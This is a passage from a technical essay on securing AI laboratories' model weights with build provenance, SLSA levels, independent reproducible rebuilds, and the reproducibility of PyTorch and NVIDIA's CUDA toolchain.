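Step 5 makes the check hard to avoid. Someone who ran an unapproved program outside Borg would still lack the certificate, so the storage service would not release the data. An AI laboratory could protect its weights in the same way, by releasing them only to programs with the right certificate.

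After a program starts, BAB checks at least once a day that the program still complies with the policy, and notifies the owners if it doesn't. Policy changes count as code changes and also need review.

Google allows some exceptions that would matter more for weights than for a search engine. In an emergency, an employee can override the check by giving a written reason. BAB then records what ran and alerts the central security team. This makes sense when a service is down, but a thief needs to copy the weights only once and could do so before anybody reads the alert.

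Google makes another exception for "iterative development of machine learning code". Researchers change such code too often for a colleague to review every version before it runs, so Google uses other controls, which it doesn't describe. At an AI laboratory, this exception could cover much of the code that reads the weights. Google also acknowledges that it often can't apply its review standards to every change that outside developers make to open-source code. For most laboratories, PyTorch would be outside code of this kind.

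Google calls its builds "verifiable", meaning that it can trace a program to its source through the provenance. The paper mentions no second build. An intruder who controlled the build service could make it compile a backdoored program and sign provenance that names the clean source. The provenance would contain the correct hash of the backdoored program, so BAB would let it run. Google guards against this by making the build service very hard to break into.

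### What the SLSA levels require

Google's ideas became the basis for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), a public framework that many companies use to grade their build security. The current version is 1.2, according to SLSA. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels for the build process:

| Level | Main requirement | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
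| L1 | Provenance exists, but may be incomplete or unsigned | Mistakes |
| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

None of the levels requires a reproducible build. The specification mentions one only as an option at L2, where the service may generate the provenance during "an after-the-fact reproducible build" instead of the original build. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* confirms that SLSA does not directly require verified reproducible builds.

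Some papers disagree, including *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (Méndez Veiga and Hänggi, 2025), which says that SLSA requires verified reproducible builds at its highest level. This claim may come from an early draft with a fourth level, which SLSA's *Requirements* preserves. A level 4 build had to be reproducible unless the developers gave a reason why it couldn't be. But this was only a "best effort" requirement. The build service could pass on the developers' claim without testing it, and nobody had to rebuild the program independently. SolarWinds was measuring itself against this draft when it reported gaps.

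A program can therefore reach L3 without anyone compiling it twice. L3 does address an attack much like SUNSPOT. In an example from SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a malicious build waits on a shared machine until another build begins, then swaps that build's source files, but the second build's provenance still lists the original files. Running each build in its own virtual machine prevents this.

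Such isolation stops attacks by ordinary users of the build service, but not by its administrators. To guard against malicious administrators, the same page recommends requiring two people to approve sensitive actions and keeping audit logs. The page tells consumers to reject the provenance unless they trust these controls, but they can't check the controls from the provenance.

### The case for provenance and the case for rebuilding

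Provenance takes little extra computation because the build service only adds a signature to work it was already doing, and the check when a program starts involves no compilation. Provenance also works for programs that differ each time they are built, such as MSI files, so a company can require it for everything it runs. Google does something close to this for billions of containers.

Checking provenance also catches some attacks that rebuilding misses. Suppose an employee builds a release from an experimental branch that nobody has reviewed. A second builder with the same instructions would compile the same branch and get the same hash, but a policy that accepts only programs whose provenance shows they were built from the reviewed branch would reject the release.

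SLSA's FAQ also questions whether rebuilding is practical for private source code. A company must either show its source to several outside rebuilders, which many companies would refuse to do, or develop several independent builders of its own. The FAQ calls the second option "likely prohibitively expensive".

The argument for rebuilding starts from the failure of a build service. In *Add verified reproducible builds, maybe as SLSA 5* (david-a-wheeler), an issue filed early in SLSA's development, the inventor of diverse double-compiling objected that the proposal assumed build systems that nobody could subvert. No such systems exist, he wrote, and SolarWinds had just shown it. A draft addition to the framework partly concedes the point. In it, SLSA calls it "very challenging" to operate a fully secure build platform, because of the many layers involved. (The addition extends provenance to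 the build platform's own components. Another approach has secure hardware, a TEE, sign the provenance.)

The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of open-source projects, has a rule that addresses this concern. A project that wants an automated server to build and sign its releases must make those builds reproducible, and someone must independently rebuild each release to check the server's output.

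Cost is a weaker objection than it looks, at least for an AI laboratory. SolarWinds set up a second build environment while supporting more than 40 products. A laboratory could require provenance for all its software but do a second build only for the code that reads model weights, which is a much smaller job. Most of the cost would come from making those builds deterministic.

An occasional match does not show that a build is deterministic. In *Verified vs. Verifiable Reproducible Builds* (Wheeler, 2025), a mailing-list discussion, Vagrant Cascadian describes a program that writes a list of two items in random order, so two builds match about half the time. A match is still good security evidence about that one release, but the next release may fail to match even if nobody has tampered with it.

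### How independent are two builders in one company?

SolarWinds found it easy to set up a second environment because identical copies of Tekton can be installed in several places. That saved money, but it also means that both environments have the same bugs. According to SLSA's FAQ, if all the rebuilders run the same software, a single malicious build request that exploits a flaw in it could compromise them all. SolarWinds' standard environment passes its build jobs on to the validation environment, so such a request could plausibly reach both.

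The builders in one company may share much else:

| Shared by both builders | What an intruder could do | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Use one stolen account to infect both | Give each builder its own team |
| Identity system | Create new administrator accounts on both | Give the second builder its own accounts and hardware keys |
| Cloud account | Replace the disk images from which both start | Run the second builder on the company's own hardware |
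| Source repository | Give both the same malicious revision | Require two reviewers, and keep a separate copy of the history |
| Build software | Exploit the same flaw in both | Use a different build system for the second |
| Compiler and libraries | Supply both with the same backdoored file | Have the second builder compile these from source |

People easily overlook the identity system, the service that decides who may log in to what. Two builders may have different administrators, buildings and software, yet accept logins from the same server. Whoever controls that server can log in to both builders as any user.

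Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let an intruder have a 5% chance of breaking into each builder directly and a 2% chance of taking over the identity system. If the builders share one identity system, the chance of losing both is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05² ≈ 0.022, or 2.2%.

If each builder has its own identity system, no more secure than the shared one, the chance that an intruder compromises a given builder is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069. The intruder now has to succeed twice, so the chance of compromising both builders is 0.069² ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%.

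In its published documents, SolarWinds answers only some of these questions. It describes limited access to each environment and hardware keys for every user, but doesn't say whether both environments rely on the same identity system. A diagram in the white paper shows two separate accounts for its pipelines, both on Amazon's cloud service. All third-party components come from one internal server, so a malicious library there would get into both builds.

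It is also unclear how the source code reaches the validation environment, which has no internet connection. If the standard environment sends the files along with the build job, an intruder there could alter them first, and the two builds would match. Comparing the builds might still have exposed SUNSPOT, which changed the source file only while the compiler was running, but a successor could easily make the change earlier. The second builder should therefore fetch the source itself and check it against the full Git hash of the approved revision.

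### Separating the roles

A company that takes these problems seriously could divide the work among five groups, with nobody in more than one:

1. *Developers* write and review the source code. They have no access to either builder.
2. *The build team* runs the first builder.
3. *The security team* runs the second builder, with its own hardware, accounts and copy of the source.
4. *The release team* looks after the signing key. The key sits in a hardware device that signs an artifact only if both builders have signed statements with the same source revision and the same hash.
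5. *The operators* run the machines that hold the weights. These machines refuse to start any program without the release signature, and the operators can't produce that signature themselves.

Because both builders must agree, a fault in either one blocks the release. The company will want a way around this rule in an emergency. SLSA's old level 4 required a second administrator to approve any exception, and here that person should come from a different group. Letting emergency code run only on machines without the weights would be safer still. The service might stay down longer, but nobody could get at the weights by staging an emergency.

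Small companies may not have enough people for five separate groups. If they have to combine some, they should merge the build and security teams last, because the comparison is worthless if one person can alter both results.

Separate teams still answer to the same management, which could order all of them to approve a bad file. An outside auditor could instead run the second builder on a machine on the company's premises. The auditor would see the source code but couldn't take it away, so companies that would never send their code to an outside rebuilder might accept this arrangement.

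The test Mike Perry proposed for Tor Browser would work here too. The security team secretly makes a harmless change to its copy of the source. If the release still goes out, the second builder provides no protection.

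## PyTorch: rebuilding a large machine-learning package

PyTorch, the library most AI researchers use to train and run neural networks, reads model weights, so a laboratory with two separate builders would want both to produce identical copies. Volunteers have done this for CPU-only versions. Laboratories need the version with GPU support, which is harder to build and has much less of a public record of reproducible builds.

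### What an installation contains

Most users install PyTorch with one command, `pip install torch`. Pip, Python's standard installer, downloads a *wheel*, a ZIP archive of ready-to-use files, from the Python Package Index (PyPI). A GPU installation has five kinds of content:

- Python code, which programmers call directly.
- Compiled C++ libraries, which do most of the work. One of them, `libtorch_cpu.so`, took up 165 MiB in version 1.9.0.
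- GPU kernels. The wheel has several compiled versions of each, for different generations of chips.
- Third-party code that PyTorch's build compiles into its own libraries. Examples are NNPACK, which speeds up neural networks on ordinary processors, and MAGMA, which does linear algebra on GPUs.
- Separate packages that pip downloads along with the wheel. They include NVIDIA's GPU libraries and Triton, a language and compiler for GPU kernels.

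Debian counts about 1.28 million lines of Python and 900,000 lines of C++ in its source package for PyTorch 2.6.0. These counts exclude NVIDIA's packages, most of which are distributed only as binaries.

### From source code to download

An official wheel goes through roughly these steps:

1. A build server downloads PyTorch's source at one Git tag, along with dozens of other projects. Git records the exact revision of each.
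2. The server starts a Docker image that already contains a compiler, NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit, Intel's mathematics library and other components.
3. Scripts generate part of the source code. A C++ compiler then translates the code for ordinary processors, and NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, translates the GPU kernels.
4. A packaging tool puts everything into a wheel and adds two lists. `METADATA` names the other packages that PyTorch needs, and `RECORD` gives the hash of every other file in the wheel.
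5. The developers upload the wheel to PyPI or to PyTorch's own server.
6. The user's pip downloads the wheel, reads `METADATA` and fetches the other packages.

Users can ask an installed copy how it was configured:

```python
import torch
print(torch.__config__.show())
```

The output in *This Shit is Hard*, the software vendor Chainguard's account of building its own PyTorch wheels, includes GCC 13.3, version 2024.2 of Intel's library and CUDA 12.8. This is a useful start for a rebuilder, but Debian's `.buildinfo` files record much more. The output text is also part of the artifact, so an intruder who altered the build could leave it unchanged.

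A rebuild can reveal code that was added during the build. In 2024, intruders hijacked the GitHub Actions workflow of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, and added a cryptocurrency miner to the wheels on PyPI. Anyone who built the same version from the project's repository would have got a wheel without the miner.

The other attack, in December 2022, happened at step 6. Test versions of PyTorch needed a package called `torchtriton`, which the project kept on its own server. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that one instead. Rebuilding PyTorch would not have helped, because the PyTorch wheel was genuine. Pip can be set to accept only packages whose hashes the user has listed in advance. This would have blocked the substitute, so a laboratory needs such a list as well as a rebuilt wheel.

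### Two build farms and two different files

Guix has two public build farms that compile its packages separately, and the command `guix challenge` compares their results. In September 2021, the farms were distributing different copies of PyTorch 1.9.0, as Courtès reported in *nnpack is not reproducible* (2021). Only the file `libtorch_cpu.so` differed.

Diffoscope was extremely slow on a file of that size, so Courtès extracted the readable text from both copies and compared that instead. Labels such as `nnp_fft8x8_with_offset_and_stream__avx2.__local0` appeared in a different order. They came from NNPACK, which uses a Python program called PeachPy to generate machine code. PeachPy numbers unnamed parts, and the numbers changed between runs.

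Courtès moved NNPACK into a separate package. PyTorch then built reproducibly, but NNPACK still didn't. He suspected a dictionary in PeachPy, but sorting it didn't help. Another developer, Kyle Meyer, then noticed that PeachPy kept the nameless parts in a Python *set*, which has no guaranteed order. Meyer replaced it with a dictionary, which keeps entries in the order they were added. NNPACK then came out the same in a couple of attempts, and Courtès applied the fix on 25 October.

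The fix changed two lines, but it took five weeks and required people willing to search through three projects. PyTorch's developers could only point out that the fault wasn't in their code.

All of this concerned a CPU-only build. Guix accepts only free software, so its main collection can't include NVIDIA's closed tools. Santos (2023) complained about the speed of Guix's PyTorch in *Python-pytorch slow*, and Spencer Skylar Chan replied that Guix doesn't build it with GPU support.

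### Debian's results

On 15 March 2025, Debian's older test service built PyTorch 2.6.0 twice on ordinary PC hardware, under deliberately different conditions, and got identical packages. Reproducible Builds' *pytorch* lists this result for Debian revision 5 of that version, but Debian's stable release contains revision 7.

This was almost certainly a CPU-only build too, because Debian keeps the GPU version in a separate package, `pytorch-cuda`. Compiling that package requires NVIDIA's toolkit and several of its libraries, according to Launchpad's *Builds for pytorch-cuda in Ubuntu Oracular*.

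Guix and Debian build PyTorch with their own compilers and replace some bundled code with their own packages, rather than trying to match the official wheel. Their results are evidence that PyTorch's source code can build reproducibly, but they can't show whether somebody has tampered with the wheel on PyPI.

Newer results are less encouraging. On 22 September 2026, Debian's *pytorch* page carried the warning "Fails to build during reproducibility testing" for version 2.12.1, as it had since July. The cause may be mundane, such as the timeout that Reproducible Builds reported for a 2024 test of an old version on 32-bit ARM processors. But a failed build gives users nothing to compare, so, like a mismatch, it leaves them without confirmation.

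PyTorch often fails to compile at all when its build environment changes. In May, Debian (2025) received a report that `pytorch-cuda` failed to build on rented Amazon machines. In September, Debian (2025) received a report that revision 8 of PyTorch 2.6.0 no longer compiled on PCs because of an error involving Gloo, a library that lets several machines train a model together.

The GPU package has since fallen far behind PyTorch's releases. Debian's *pytorch-cuda* page shows that the package dropped out of the testing suite in November 2025, and lists no reproducibility result. At the start of February 2026 the package was still at version 2.6.0, while PyTorch had reached 2.10.0. In August 2026 the maintainer, Mo Zhou, tried to repair the CUDA build and noted that some dependencies were still missing.

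In a smaller success, two builds of an extension package that adds a few operations to PyTorch matched on PC hardware in November 2025, according to Reproducible Builds' *pytorch-scatter*. None of these results covers vLLM or FlashAttention, a library of fast GPU kernels for language models. Both include their own compiled GPU code, so a laboratory would have to test each separately.

Debian also lists ten open security issues in version 2.12.1, including one in the code that loads exported models, and an exact rebuild would contain all of them.

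### Two studies of Python packages

Two studies from the summer of 2026 measured how often outsiders can rebuild packages from PyPI. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, started with 12,180 releases of popular packages. They excluded 1,731 because these contained compiled code, which rules out PyTorch. They gave the other 10,449 to two automatic rebuilding tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild:

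| | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a wheel | 7,106 | 5,908 |
| Identical to the one on PyPI, bit for bit | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilt) | 1,131 (19.1%) |
| Confirmed source and equivalent wheel | 3,588 (50.5%) | 4,374 (74.0%) |

The last row uses a weaker test, which ignores differences that the researchers consider harmless. Dietrich and White report higher rates for this test, 60.2% and 78.9%, because they exclude rebuilds whose source they couldn't confirm.

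Most of the variation in the wheels was in metadata. A wheel records the name and version of the tool that packaged it, so two people with slightly different tools get different files even if the program is the same. This difference also changes hashes in `RECORD`.

Many failures happened before compilation began. Macaron couldn't identify the source repository in 1,400 cases. OSS Rebuild failed on one release of LiteLLM, the library that attackers backdoored in 2026, because it didn't support LiteLLM's packaging tool.

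Provenance can also point to the wrong source. The signed provenance for version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a testing tool, recorded the revision that had started the release process, but the developers published the next revision, which changed the version number. Macaron followed the provenance and built version 1.5.1.

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* covered 34,005 packages, including compiled ones, from four registries. Half of the 9,000 PyPI packages came with signed provenance. For the other half, the researchers' pipeline completed 49.1% of the rebuilds, and 64.6% of those passed at least its weakest test, so about 32% of the PyPI packages without provenance were rebuilt and passed.

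Packages with provenance did much better, but the provenance itself accounted for little of the difference. When the researchers rebuilt the same PyPI packages with and without the recorded source revision, using the revision raised the success rate by only 3.6 percentage points. Projects that publish provenance also tend to have tidier builds.

Wheels with compiled parts passed far less often than pure Python ones, because the output depends on the compiler, its settings and the processor it targets. Even a small version change can alter the output. Tidesurf's developers used version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python-like code into C, while the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different C files.

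A laboratory that compiles its own copy of PyTorch avoids much of this trouble. It chooses the source revision and can give both builders the same tools, so it doesn't have to reconstruct how someone else built the package. It still has to deal with the compiled code, the harder part, which the first study left out.

### Accepting files that are nearly identical

If only one wheel in six matches exactly, a strict rule would reject most of PyPI, and engineers would soon stop reading the alerts. Both studies therefore accept some wheels that differ. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* defines four levels of equivalence. The researchers didn't apply the fourth, for files that differ but demonstrably behave the same, because the necessary analysis may be unavailable or unreliable. They used the other three:

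| Level | What must match | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Every byte of the wheel | Nothing |
| L2 | The contents of every file in it | File times, order, compression, ownership and permissions |
| L3 | The contents, apart from a fixed list of exceptions | Documentation, package metadata, generated version files |

L2 is nearly as strong as L1 for most purposes, since someone who can change only a file's date can't add instructions. L3 is riskier because its list of exceptions for PyPI includes `METADATA` and the generated file `_version.py`, both of which can affect what runs.

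Suppose an intruder on the build server adds one line to `METADATA`:

```
Requires-Dist: torch-fastmath
```

This invented package isn't part of the PyTorch wheel, and every program in the wheel is still identical to the rebuilt one. But pip reads the line and installs `torch-fastmath`, which can contain anything. A test that accepts any change in `METADATA` would miss the attack. An intruder could also put commands in `_version.py`, which is ordinary Python code that runs when another part of the package imports it. The researchers warn that passing L3 doesn't prove that every ignored difference is harmless.

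Dietrich and White's tool, daleq4py, converts both lists of required packages to a standard form and compares them rather than ignoring them, so an additional package would cause a mismatch. For Python files, it removes comments and formatting and compares the remaining code. It also records which rule removed each difference, so a person can check.

The result is reliable only if the rules are. Dietrich and White reviewed theirs by hand and have no machine-checked proof that the rules never hide a change in behaviour. They also wrote them for packages without compiled code. Similar rules for machine code would be much harder to write, because changing a single bit can create a security hole, as in the OpenSSH example. Repairing PeachPy was safer than making a comparison tool ignore the shuffled labels in NNPACK, even though the labels looked harmless.

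Some tools, including OSS Rebuild, rewrite both wheels into a standard form before comparing them. The laboratory can reduce the risk from ignored differences by installing the rewritten wheel instead of the original, so that anything hidden in the parts the tool discards never reaches its machines. Daleq4py doesn't allow this because its standard form is a list of facts, not a working wheel.

A sensible rule for code that reads weights would be to require identical contents for every program and library and have a person approve any change to the list of required packages.

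### What the machines cost

Rebuilding small Python packages takes few computing resources. Dietrich and White ran all their rebuilds on one Apple computer with 12 processor cores and 36 GB of memory. The rebuilds used 1.8 TB of storage and took about 24 days, or about 100 seconds per attempt across two tools and 10,449 releases.

PyTorch with CUDA takes far longer, mainly because of the GPU kernels. Chainguard publishes the cost of testing its wheels but not of compiling them, so the estimate below rests on assumptions:

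- One wheel takes six hours on a rented machine with 32 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory.
- The machine costs $2 an hour. Chainguard paid $0.74 for one with eight virtual processors and a GPU, and compiling doesn't require a GPU.
- There are eight releases a year. PyTorch went from version 2.6 to 2.14 between early 2025 and September 2026, or about five versions a year, and three more allow for corrections such as 2.12.1.

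Chainguard planned for four versions of Python and three of CUDA, which makes 12 wheels per release. A laboratory may need only one of these, but it may also change PyTorch and compile it every working day.

| What each rebuilder compiles | Builds a year | One rebuilder | Three rebuilders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wheel per release | 8 | $96 | $288 |
| All 12 wheels per release | 96 | $1,152 | $3,456 |
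| One wheel every working day | 250 | $3,000 | $9,000 |

Storage adds little to the cost. If a rebuilder keeps 100 GB for each release, including the compiler and all the libraries, a year's eight releases take up 800 GB. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them costs $192 a year.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Even at ten times the price, three rebuilders that compile PyTorch every working day would cost $90,000 a year, which is small compared with what a frontier laboratory spends on training.

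A laboratory could also use PyTorch's `TORCH_CUDA_ARCH_LIST` setting to compile the GPU kernels only for the chips it owns, which shortens the build considerably. The result will not match the official wheel, but the laboratory's own rebuilders can still compare their copies with each other.

### What the engineers cost

Chainguard's account gives a better idea of where the money goes. The company had already compiled PyTorch for its container images for over a year when it started on the wheels. It expected the work to be straightforward, and then ran into one problem after another:

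- PyTorch's build uses whatever it finds on the machine. Chainguard's build environment happened to contain OpenBLAS, a mathematics library, and the build included it without being told to. The finished program crashed, at least partly because NumPy had brought its own copy of the same library.
- If Triton is missing during the build, PyTorch leaves it off the list of required packages, and many tests fail later. Triton in turn needs one exact revision of LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, which Chainguard had to compile first.
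- Adding a ready-made copy of MAGMA increased the size of the wheels by 4 GB. Chainguard switched to compiling MAGMA the way PyTorch does.
- The wheels have to run on old versions of Linux. Chainguard first tried including a private copy of the standard C++ library, which caused more crashes. It ended up adapting the compiler patches that the official build images use.
- NVIDIA publishes the source of NCCL, which moves data between GPUs, before it publishes the matching wheel. Chainguard's system sometimes asked for a wheel that didn't exist yet.

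Two builders must share each of these inputs before their files can match. The OpenBLAS case is typical, since nobody had listed that library as an input. Restricting a build to a fixed list of packages, as Guix does, prevents this kind of accident.

Chainguard wanted to use its own compiler to build a wheel with the same features and test results as the official one, without trying to match it bit for bit. A customer who installs Chainguard's wheel therefore trusts its build machines instead of PyTorch's, and still has no second result to compare with it. The company also sells these wheels, so it has some reason to emphasise how difficult they are to make.

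Because Chainguard's files differed from the official ones, it had to test them thoroughly. A full run of PyTorch's tests took over 30 hours on one GPU. Testing all 12 wheels, and the official ones for comparison, would have taken 720 hours and cost $22,564 on machines with eight GPUs. The company estimated that using older GPUs, and running the tests that need several GPUs separately, would cost about $532 plus $350. A rebuilder whose file is identical to the official one can skip this testing, since the official test results apply to it.

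Chainguard doesn't say how many hours its staff spent. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, and needs six months to make the CUDA build reproducible, that work costs $150,000. If keeping it reproducible then takes a quarter of the engineer's time, it costs another $75,000 a year, more than 20 times the $3,456 for three rebuilders that compile every wheel of every release.

The upkeep takes real work, because each new version can bring new differences. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2025), a developer about to update PyTorch expects that the update "might break the -cuda variant again". Another says that compiling two similar packages, TensorFlow and JAX's compiled library, always takes a day on a laptop. A build that fails near the end can use up most of a working day.

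A correction like Kyle Meyer's benefits everyone who compiles the program, so laboratories could pay for such work jointly even if they compete in everything else. Coding agents may also make the labour cheaper. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* reports that diagnosing a mismatch by hand took 30 to 60 minutes. For another 134 packages, an agent suggested a cause, corrected it in the build environment and checked whether the files came closer to matching, and a second agent reviewed the answer. The same method applies to PyTorch, although it is far bigger than most of those packages.

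### What a shared cache saves and what it risks

Most of PyTorch's source doesn't change from one day to the next. A *build cache* stores compiled components so that the next build can reuse them. If compiling the unchanged components takes five of the six hours, a cached build takes one hour and costs $2 instead of $12. A rebuilder that compiles every working day would save $2,500 a year.

Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, uses Nix to build GPU kernels. *Why Nix?* explains that the company's Kernel Builder uses it to fix the versions of CUDA, PyTorch and the C++ tools, and caches the results. The page also claims that Nix ensures "the same inputs always produce identical outputs", but reports no test of this. Nix fixes the inputs, but the outputs can still differ if a tool behaves randomly. Guix works in much the same way, and its two build farms still produced different copies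 of PyTorch from the same recipe.

A cache that several rebuilders use can also make them all fail in the same way. If three of them take MAGMA from the same cache and an intruder has replaced it there with a backdoored copy, all three report the same hash. If one Guix farm had copied its PyTorch from the other in 2021, the two builds would have matched and the fault in PeachPy would have gone unnoticed.

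Rebuilders can save almost as much time more safely by each keeping a private cache. If an intruder poisons one cache, the other rebuilders get a different hash. Another safer option is to share a component after two rebuilders have compiled it separately and got the same result, though this works only for components that already build reproducibly.

A private cache can still preserve an old compromise long after the company has cleaned the machine. Every rebuilder should therefore compile each new PyTorch release once with an empty cache before the release goes to the machines that hold the weights. This takes six hours and, at the prices assumed here, costs $12 per rebuilder. The wait matters more than the money when the release contains an urgent security fix.

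## CUDA: code that arrives only as binaries

CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running general-purpose programs on its GPUs. It includes a compiler, libraries and drivers, and PyTorch relies on all of them when it uses an NVIDIA GPU. PyTorch's source is public, so two builders can compile it and compare the results. But outsiders can't rebuild the tools that turn GPU kernels into machine code, or several libraries that handle the weights directly, because NVIDIA distributes them only as binaries.

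### From one source file to CPU and GPU code

A CUDA source file has a name ending in `.cu` and can contain code for two kinds of processor. The *host code* runs on the CPU and the *device code* on the GPU. The command `nvcc` separates the two and starts a series of other programs to compile them. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Compile Times for CUDA C++* and NVIDIA's *NVCC* (2025) describe the main stages:

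| Step | Tool | What it does | Public source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GCC or another host compiler | Expands the file's macros and headers, once for each kind of processor | Yes, for GCC |
| 2 | `cudafe++` | Rewrites the host code as standard C++ | No |
| 3 | `cicc` | Compiles the device code to PTX | No |
| 4 | `ptxas` | Turns PTX into machine code for one type of GPU | No |
| 5 | `fatbinary` | Packs PTX and machine code for several GPUs into one container | No |
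| 6 | GCC | Compiles the host code, with the container inside it | Yes |
| 7 | `nvlink`, if needed, and the system's linker | Join the compiled files into a program | Only the system's linker |

PTX is a readable assembly language for a virtual GPU. One compiled file can work on several generations of chips because `ptxas` can translate the PTX for each of them later. Step 2 is necessary because GCC can't compile CUDA's additions to C++, such as the notation for starting a kernel. According to *cuda compilation toolchain*, a page from Warsaw University of Technology, `cudafe++` replaces these additions with ordinary C++.

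NVIDIA's (2026) manual for CUDA 13.4, published in July, still describes the GPU compilers and assembler as proprietary. *EDG 6.6 Frontend*, part of an unofficial analysis of NVIDIA's tools, reports that one of these compilers, `cicc`, combines a commercial C++ front end from Edison Design Group with a back end based on LLVM, the open-source compiler project. NVIDIA keeps its modified version of LLVM private, which LLVM's licence allows.

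Running `nvcc --dryrun foo.cu` lists the individual commands, but NVIDIA warns developers not to copy them into build scripts because the internal steps can change with every release.

By default, `nvcc` also copies NVIDIA's precompiled CUDA runtime library into each program, so part of the finished file is machine code that no rebuilder has compiled.

### A small file with a new hash every time

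Even with identical tools, `nvcc` can produce different files. In *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user of CUDA 12.6 posted this complete source file, `foo.cu`:

```cpp
namespace
{
  constexpr int MyVariable = 1;
}
```

The user compiled it twice with the same command on the same computer. The first object file's hash began with `1427f8aa`, and the second's began with `b9638413`. Without the surrounding `namespace { }`, the hashes matched.

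A namespace without a name, or *anonymous namespace*, keeps its contents private to one source file. Two files can then each have their own `MyVariable`. To keep the two apart, the compiler gives each one a longer internal name. In the first build this was:

```
_ZN44_GLOBAL__N__432e6cba_6_foo_cu_a222da5b_37308L10MyVariableE
```

In the second build, only the number 37308 had changed, to 37378. *Module ID & Registration*, from the same unofficial analysis, explains how `cudafe++` assembles the name:

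| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| `432e6cba` | A checksum of the compiler options |
| `6_foo_cu` | The length of the file name, and the name itself |
| `a222da5b` | A checksum of a file's modification time and the working directory |
| `37308` | The process number that the operating system gave the compiler |

Linux gives each program it starts a new process number, usually a little higher than the last. One run of `nvcc` starts several programs, so an increase of 70 between builds is plausible. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this explanation, but it fits the posted names exactly.

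The process number keeps names distinct when a build compiles the same source file twice at the same moment and links both results. Identical names could make the program load the wrong GPU code. But using a random or changing number also makes the build unreproducible.

If the analysis is right about the modification time and the directory, two rebuilders who download the source on different days would get different names even if their process numbers matched. The forum test could not show this because the user compiled both times on one computer.

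### The compiler option and other workarounds

The forum user reported the bug to NVIDIA, but the thread contains no answer from the company. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Features Archive*, CUDA 12.9 added an option, `--frandom-seed`, that addresses the problem by replacing the random numbers in symbol and variable names with a value the builder chooses. NVIDIA says the option can produce identical PTX and object files.

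CUDA 13 doesn't appear to have made this the default, since the option is still in the manual for version 13.4. Version 13.0 changed which GPU symbols other libraries can see, as NVIDIA explains in a post on compiler updates, but that is separate from how the compiler generates the names.

A builder could use the option like this:

```
nvcc -c src/foo.cu -o foo.o \
     --objdir-as-tempdir --frandom-seed=src/foo.cu
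```

Builds can also differ because the object file contains the name of a temporary file, which can change each time. The `--objdir-as-tempdir` option keeps that name constant.

Each source file needs its own seed, or the names generated for two files could clash. GCC has a similar option, and Reproducible Builds suggests using the file name as the seed. Google's build tool Bazel automatically passes the name of the output file as the seed. Large projects often have several files with the same name, so the seed should include the path within the project.

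NVIDIA's description mentions random numbers, but not process numbers, file times or directories. Before relying on the option, a laboratory should therefore compile the four-line file on two machines, in different directories and with different file dates. If the hashes still differ, or the laboratory has to use an older version of CUDA, there are other workarounds:

- *Give the compiler the same process number each time.* In a fresh container, process numbers start again from 1. This works only if the build always starts its programs in the same order, which a parallel build doesn't. Each container also needs its own temporary directory. In *Avoid generating temp files in /tmp while nvcc compiling*, a user describes how containers with the same process numbers shared one directory and overwrote each other's files.
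- *Remove the anonymous namespaces.* This is easy in one's own code, but it would mean maintaining changes to PyTorch and every library it includes.
- *Supply the identifier in a file.* According to *Module ID & Registration*, `cudafe++` can read it from a file instead of calculating it. NVIDIA doesn't document this as an option for `nvcc` users, so an update could break it.

Deleting the varying names after compilation might work for `MyVariable`, which the finished program doesn't need by name, but it wouldn't work for a kernel in an anonymous namespace. The host code uses the kernel's name to find it in the GPU code.

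### What a laboratory can do with each component

A fixed seed only helps with code that the laboratory compiles. For the rest of NVIDIA's software, there are three possibilities:

| Component | What it does | What a laboratory can do |
|---|---|---|
| NCCL | Moves data between GPUs | Rebuild it from source |
| CUTLASS | Provides C++ templates for matrix multiplication | Rebuild it from source |
| Open kernel modules | Control the GPU from within the Linux kernel | Rebuild them from source |
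| cuBLAS and cuDNN | Provide ready-made matrix and neural-network operations | Compare the hash |
| User-space driver and CUDA runtime | Load kernels and manage GPU memory | Compare the hash |
| `cicc`, `ptxas` and the other tools inside `nvcc` | Compile GPU code | Compare the hash |
| GPU firmware | Runs on small processors inside the GPU | Accept NVIDIA's signature |

NCCL and CUTLASS contain device code, so rebuilding them from source requires `ptxas` and possibly `cicc`. CUTLASS also has a newer Python interface, CuTe DSL, which depends on compiler components that NVIDIA distributes only as binaries. A laboratory that wants to rebuild all its kernels should check which interface each one uses.

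The kernel modules are different because they run on the CPU and an ordinary C compiler can build them. They have been the default on Linux since CUDA 12.6, for GPUs of the Turing generation (2018) or later. The driver's version message contains the builder's user name, the host name and the build date, so all three have to be the same for two builds to match.

The open modules leave much of the driver's work to firmware on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a part of the GPU. NVIDIA ships this firmware as a binary, so the public source covers less of the driver than the word "open" suggests.

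NVIDIA publishes SHA-256 hashes for the components of its toolkit. On Linux, package managers can also check NVIDIA's signature on its package lists. Passing these checks shows only that the file is the one NVIDIA released. The backdoored Orion update from SolarWinds would have passed the same kind of checks.

Checking hashes is still worthwhile, especially if laboratories compare theirs with each other. Comparing them would expose targeted delivery, such as an altered copy of cuBLAS sent to only one laboratory along with a false hash that matches it. This doesn't require source code, and competitors would reveal nothing more sensitive than which versions they use.

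A project can base such a check on fixed versions. XLA, an open-source compiler for machine learning, lets builders specify exact releases, such as CUDA 12.3.2 and cuDNN 9.1.1, according to OpenXLA's *Hermetic CUDA overview*. All builders then start from the same releases.

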